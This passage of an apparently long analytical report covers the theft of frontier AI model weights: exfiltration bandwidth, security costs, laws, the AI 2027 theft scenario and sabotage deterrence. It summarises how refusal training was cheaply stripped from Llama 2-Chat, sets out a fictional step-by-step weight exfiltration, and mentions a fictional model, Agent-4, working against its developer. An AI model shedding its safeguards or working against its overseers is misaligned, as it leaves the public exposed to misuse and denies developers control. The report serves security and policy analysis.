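1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 63 million seconds ≈ 200,000 bits per second

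At four bytes per token, that is about 6,200 tokens a second, or the full output of six of Lermen's research agents. With 10,000 agents in the enclave, only about one token in 1,600 could leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could reduce the traffic by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending out only a plan from the strong model for weaker models to carry out.

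This might suit a laboratory that used its best model only for research, but not one that also sold it to millions of customers. The limit would be weaker against a thief who controlled several enclaves, and useless against one who bribed staff to carry a drive out.

Anthropic already supplies versions of Claude to the American government on isolated, classified networks, where every user needs a security clearance. But running a finished model for officials is much easier than developing a new one in isolation. There is also no public evidence about how well those networks would resist a top-priority attack on the weights.

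Two years may also be longer than necessary. If a rival would have an equally good model within six months, delaying a theft by six months would remove most of the benefit to the rival's research. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need protection for longer. It is unclear from the evidence whether a laboratory could protect a model for two years, but none has publicly claimed that it could do so today.

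### What secrecy would cost

Stronger security slows research in ways that are hard to measure in advance. Engineers wait for approvals, code has to pass checks before it runs, and people in different compartments cannot combine their ideas. With ten top compartments, there are 45 pairs of subjects that no single researcher could study in full. Anthropic's prototypes should eventually provide better evidence, but the company has not published an estimate of the slowdown.

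Automation increases both the value of theft and the progress a laboratory loses when security slows its research. A laboratory with a research uplift of 3 makes 36 months of normal progress in a year, so security measures that slow it by 10% would set it back 3.6 months. If a successful theft would give a rival 6 months of progress, as in the stronger worked example, the measures would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by 60 percentage points just to preserve the laboratory's lead. If they slowed research by only 3%, a reduction of 18 points would be enough.

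This example counts only the lead over one rival. It leaves out repeated thefts, which would make security more valuable, and any harm a stolen model might do to the public. A company that considers only its own lead may therefore choose less protection than society would want. It may also choose less if its competitors do, because stronger protection would slow it down but not them.

Hiring would become harder too. Some researchers would refuse to report their relationships, give up foreign travel or live at a guarded site. American government clearances normally require citizenship, but many researchers at the American laboratories come from abroad. A laboratory that could hire only citizens might lose some of the researchers whose discoveries it wants to protect. Automation could eventually ease this problem if a few trusted people could supervise most of the work.

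Outsiders would also know less about what the laboratories were doing. Anthropic already withholds details of its defences, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. Laboratories have good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the same secrecy can hide poor security, dangerous experiments or exaggerated claims. Independent evaluators with full access could check for these problems, though each would be another person a spy might recruit. RAND's benchmark for ISL2 includes protected channels for whistleblowers, which become more important as fewer people can see the work.

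Stronger protection would also make laboratories more dependent on the state. A government can check job candidates against intelligence files, share secret warnings and give laboratories access to its approved suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use the American government's Trusted Foundry programme for secure chips only if they have a government contract. But a government that decides who may work at a laboratory and what it may publish also gains influence over what the laboratory builds. Countries whose companies cannot get this kind of government help would find it harder to develop leading models securely.

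### Legal duties

California and the European Union now regulate some aspects of AI laboratories' security, but neither requires a laboratory to be able to withstand attacks by national governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. Each company decides how strong its protection should be, but California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

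SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign government without having to report it under this rule. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 would treat the theft of weights as a critical incident, but it is not law.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the buildings and equipment that hold them. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. The code does not require companies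 to protect a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

Both sets of rules focus on weights and cover research secrets much less. A company might comply fully and still have its most valuable training method leak at a conference.

The American government's publicly known help has so far been mainly warnings and criminal investigations, such as the September advisory on distillation and the arrest of Alfozan. Agencies may also share secret intelligence with the laboratories. There is no public sign of a government programme that vets laboratory staff or provides the secure buildings that SL5 would require.

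## What would a successful theft change?

If a thief steals a leading model's weights, the laboratory still has its own copy, its chips and its staff. The damage comes from what the thief does with the stolen copy, and from how the laboratory and its government react if they find out. A theft could become a catastrophe if someone used the model as a weapon, if the leading laboratory skipped safety work to stay ahead, or if fear of theft led governments to attack each other's AI projects. Each of these outcomes depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

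### A model without its safeguards

Some of a closed model's safeguards are filters on the developer's servers, and others come from training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing. In 2023 the researcher Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed the refusal training from Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, using one chip and less than $200. The model then refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests. Retraining a model with trillions of parameters would take more hardware, but far less than its developer used to build it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest cyber range with its safeguards switched off, which gives some idea of the capabilities a thief would gain.

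In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine the same problem with biological weapons. Terrorists can do little with the fictional model Agent-3-mini while it runs on its developer's servers, because it is hard to trick. But when an outside evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for designing one.

A theft adds danger only if the stolen model can do serious harm that free models cannot. Someone who stole Claude Mythos 5 at its release in June would have been about five months ahead of anyone who waited for a comparable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is long enough for many attacks, but the advantage would have been temporary.

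The harm also requires a thief who wants to cause it or who fails to protect the copy from someone who does. A government is less likely than a terrorist group to release a virus, because a pandemic could kill its own people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the public release of a dangerous model's weights as worse than their theft by a rival state. However, a state that can steal a model may not be able to guard it, and a second thief could then take the copy.

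### Less time for safety

A laboratory that is well ahead can delay a new model to test it for dangerous behaviour. With a six-month lead, for example, it can spend four months on tests and still be two months ahead. If a theft cuts its lead to two months, the same tests would leave it two months behind, assuming its rival does not stop to run its own.

Losing its lead matters only if the laboratory would otherwise have used it for safety. There is some evidence that laboratories delay work, such as OpenAI's pause on its Astra model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed training. But a company may also use its lead to develop new products, in which case a theft would reduce safety work by less.

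The effect also depends on whether the laboratory knows about the theft. If it doesn't, the theft gives it no reason to hurry, and it may continue testing carefully while a rival it believes to be six months behind is about to overtake it.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

In mid-2026, the scenario's fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by about six months. By January 2027 OpenBrain has an internal model, Agent-2, that triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. Chinese intelligence services, which have been stealing OpenBrain's research secrets for years, steal Agent-2's weights in February. They had expected to get only one chance at the weights, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security.

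An insider's administrator login gives the thieves control of about 25 servers. They extract encryption keys from the servers' protected memory and copy about 4% of the three-terabyte file from each. At nearly one gigabyte a second, copying each piece takes about two minutes, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI agent monitoring network traffic detects the theft too late to stop it. If hardware had limited each server to one megabit per second, copying each piece would have taken more than nine days.

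The American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. American soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team, and in May the government requires security clearances for everyone working on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and staff sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers.

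By August DeepCent is only two months behind, but each month of lag represents more progress as research speeds up. At OpenBrain's pace in mid-2026, 1.5 times normal, a six-month lag amounted to nine months of normal progress in algorithms. OpenBrain's pace rises from 10 times normal in June 2027 to 25 times in August, so a two-month lag now amounts to at least 20 months of normal progress. DeepCent moves at less than half that pace, mainly because it is short of chips. The theft may therefore have helped it reduce its lag in months while it fell further behind in research. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not estimate how far behind it would have been without the theft.

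In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks the company to stop using it. Opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind, so the theft has become an argument against caution. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

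The theft is one of the less controversial parts of the story, since most of the security professionals in Dean's polls expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. Sceptics have more reason to question how quickly research accelerates afterwards. OpenBrain goes from automated coding in March to a model better than any human researcher by September, which conflicts with Erdil's view that automating research alone would not bring enormous progress. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves pushed back their central estimate for automated coding by a year and a half. If research accelerates more slowly, a two-month lead is worth less and both governments have more time to negotiate.

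The scenario also seems too optimistic about later thefts. After February, OpenBrain closes most of its fast outside connections, and nobody steals the weights of its later models. But if much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a thief might capture that ability by distilling stolen transcripts. Limiting outgoing data would do less to stop this than to stop the theft of weights.

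### What fear of theft can do

Governments and laboratories may react to the possibility of theft long before any theft happens. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the United States should treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need federal clearances, and the government would audit the data centres. Arnold, a political scientist, proposes this despite having written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy.

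Such measures would make theft harder, but they would also leave a foreign government less certain about what was happening inside the laboratory. It might assume the worst and speed up its own programme. The laboratory also has a reason to hurry, because a model loses much of its value to its owner once a rival has a copy. The *AI 2027* scenario describes a more dangerous reaction, in which the victim retaliates with cyberattacks.

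### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments could use the threat of such attacks to create stability. They argue that a state that controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state, and that one that built it and lost control might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. If each state knew that the others could and would do this, none would gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

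They expect states to escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival is building, and insiders or hackers might then quietly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder and suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome. The threat alone might be enough if it persuaded governments to restrain their own laboratories.

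Under this system, spying tells a government which data centre matters and how close the project is to automating its research. It can also prevent an unnecessary attack by showing that a suspicious building only runs a chatbot. Stealing the weights could replace sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything. A reader defending MAIM made this point in reply to Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, calling weight theft arguably a type of "maiming attack".

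Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that AI models improve a little at a time, so a rival never sees an obvious moment to act comparable to a missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), also by Arnold, adds that spies tend to count chips and data centres and may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason.

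Missing a rival's bid for superintelligence could be disastrous, and so could acting on a false alarm. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a serious bid in any month, and spies detect 80% of such bids but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Only about a quarter of their alarms would then be real, and a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

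The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose to the sabotage. It might as well continue. An attacker could lose much more. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could not be sure that a strike on an American data centre would stay limited. The victim could also rebuild the data centre.

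Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM depends on stopping a project early, not on retaliating after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. They compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also think vague red lines can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. But a laboratory can automate its research without causing anything as visible as a blackout. Hendrycks and Khoja name one warning sign, a very large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help, and expect the path from there to superintelligence to take months or years. Some critics think it could take days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond.

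A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost all hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. A laboratory could still guard its weights closely while letting inspectors confirm what the data centre was doing. But isolated networks and guarded buildings keep out saboteurs as well as thieves, so it is hard to prevent theft without also preventing sabotage.

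Other strategists want stability without standing threats of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the United States more resilient, so that it depends less on being first. A country that could withstand its rival's best AI would have less reason to panic after a theft.

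### Can the leader afford to wait?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the leading laboratories should slow down so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get lasting access inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to support the plan, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He opposes a full pause and wants to keep export controls on chips.

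The speed limit would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but a thief could ignore it. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research, the new one triples it, and someone steals the new model on the first day of a 90-day wait. If the thief has enough chips and gets the model working at once, it can do research at triple speed for three months while the owner works at double speed. The wait gives the thief a head start, so weight security matters most while the laboratory is holding its model back.

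But a slowdown also gives a thief less to steal. A rival that keeps up mainly by copying will slow down when the leader does, while one with good methods of its own can keep going.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. If so, theft is less of a threat to pacing, since stealing a model or a method does not transfer any chips. But Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies compete. A national advantage in chips helps the leading laboratory less if its American competitors own most of them. In *AI 2027*, for example, American companies together have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, seven times DeepCent's share, but OpenBrain alone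 has only 20%, twice DeepCent's share.

Amodei also argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, disagrees. The answer depends partly on how much of the lead a theft could remove. If the lead consists mostly of better models and methods, a thief could take much of it in one operation.

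An agreement with China would help, but the September essay also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China and crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the plan.

Even willing governments would need to check that the other side was keeping its word, and spies could help. In the arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to monitor the other. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether the models inside are designing their successors. A spy who could read the research logs might be able to tell. But the same spy could also copy the logs, and the other government would not know whether the spy had come to check compliance or to steal. Official inspectors who could see how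 the chips were used, but not the weights or the methods, would be less threatening.

Stolen models could undermine such an agreement too. A country that promised to stop training stronger models might secretly run one it had stolen. A few copies would be easy to hide, but inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the thousands of chips needed to automate research.

### Reasons to worry less

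Some people would be glad to see a leader lose its monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney observe that theft could let China stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind, which would make American domination less likely. The same argument could apply to a single company that gained too much power over its own government. Still, a secret theft gives the model to one more government, not to the public. Balancing power this way may also reduce safety, because the two rivals could end up so close that neither feels able to slow down.

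Others doubt that a small lead is worth much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American security experts and found none who were confident about how AI would change the balance of power. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told them that AI's effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well those forces absorbed it. If he is right, a stolen model might sit in an intelligence agency for years before it changed how the army fights. The objection is weaker for automated research, because an AI laboratory already knows how to use such a model.

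Warnings about theft can also benefit the companies that issue them. *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a commentary in the state-run China Daily, attributes calls to protect closed models to fear of competitors. China has its own interest in making that argument, but the companies do have a conflict of interest. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and Arnold's plan would have the government share the cost of security, which he says would strengthen the leading laboratories financially. A company's warning may still be true when the company profits from it, so outsiders need evidence from other sources.

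Fear of espionage can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to China. Several of these prosecutions failed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it had created an appearance of racial bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as researchers.

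AI laboratories could repeat this mistake and do themselves considerable harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible" and note that many Chinese nationals work at American laboratories. Excluding them might lead some to join Chinese competitors and take what they know with them. It would not necessarily remove the spies either. In *AI 2027*, the last spy left at OpenBrain after the clearances is not a Chinese national.
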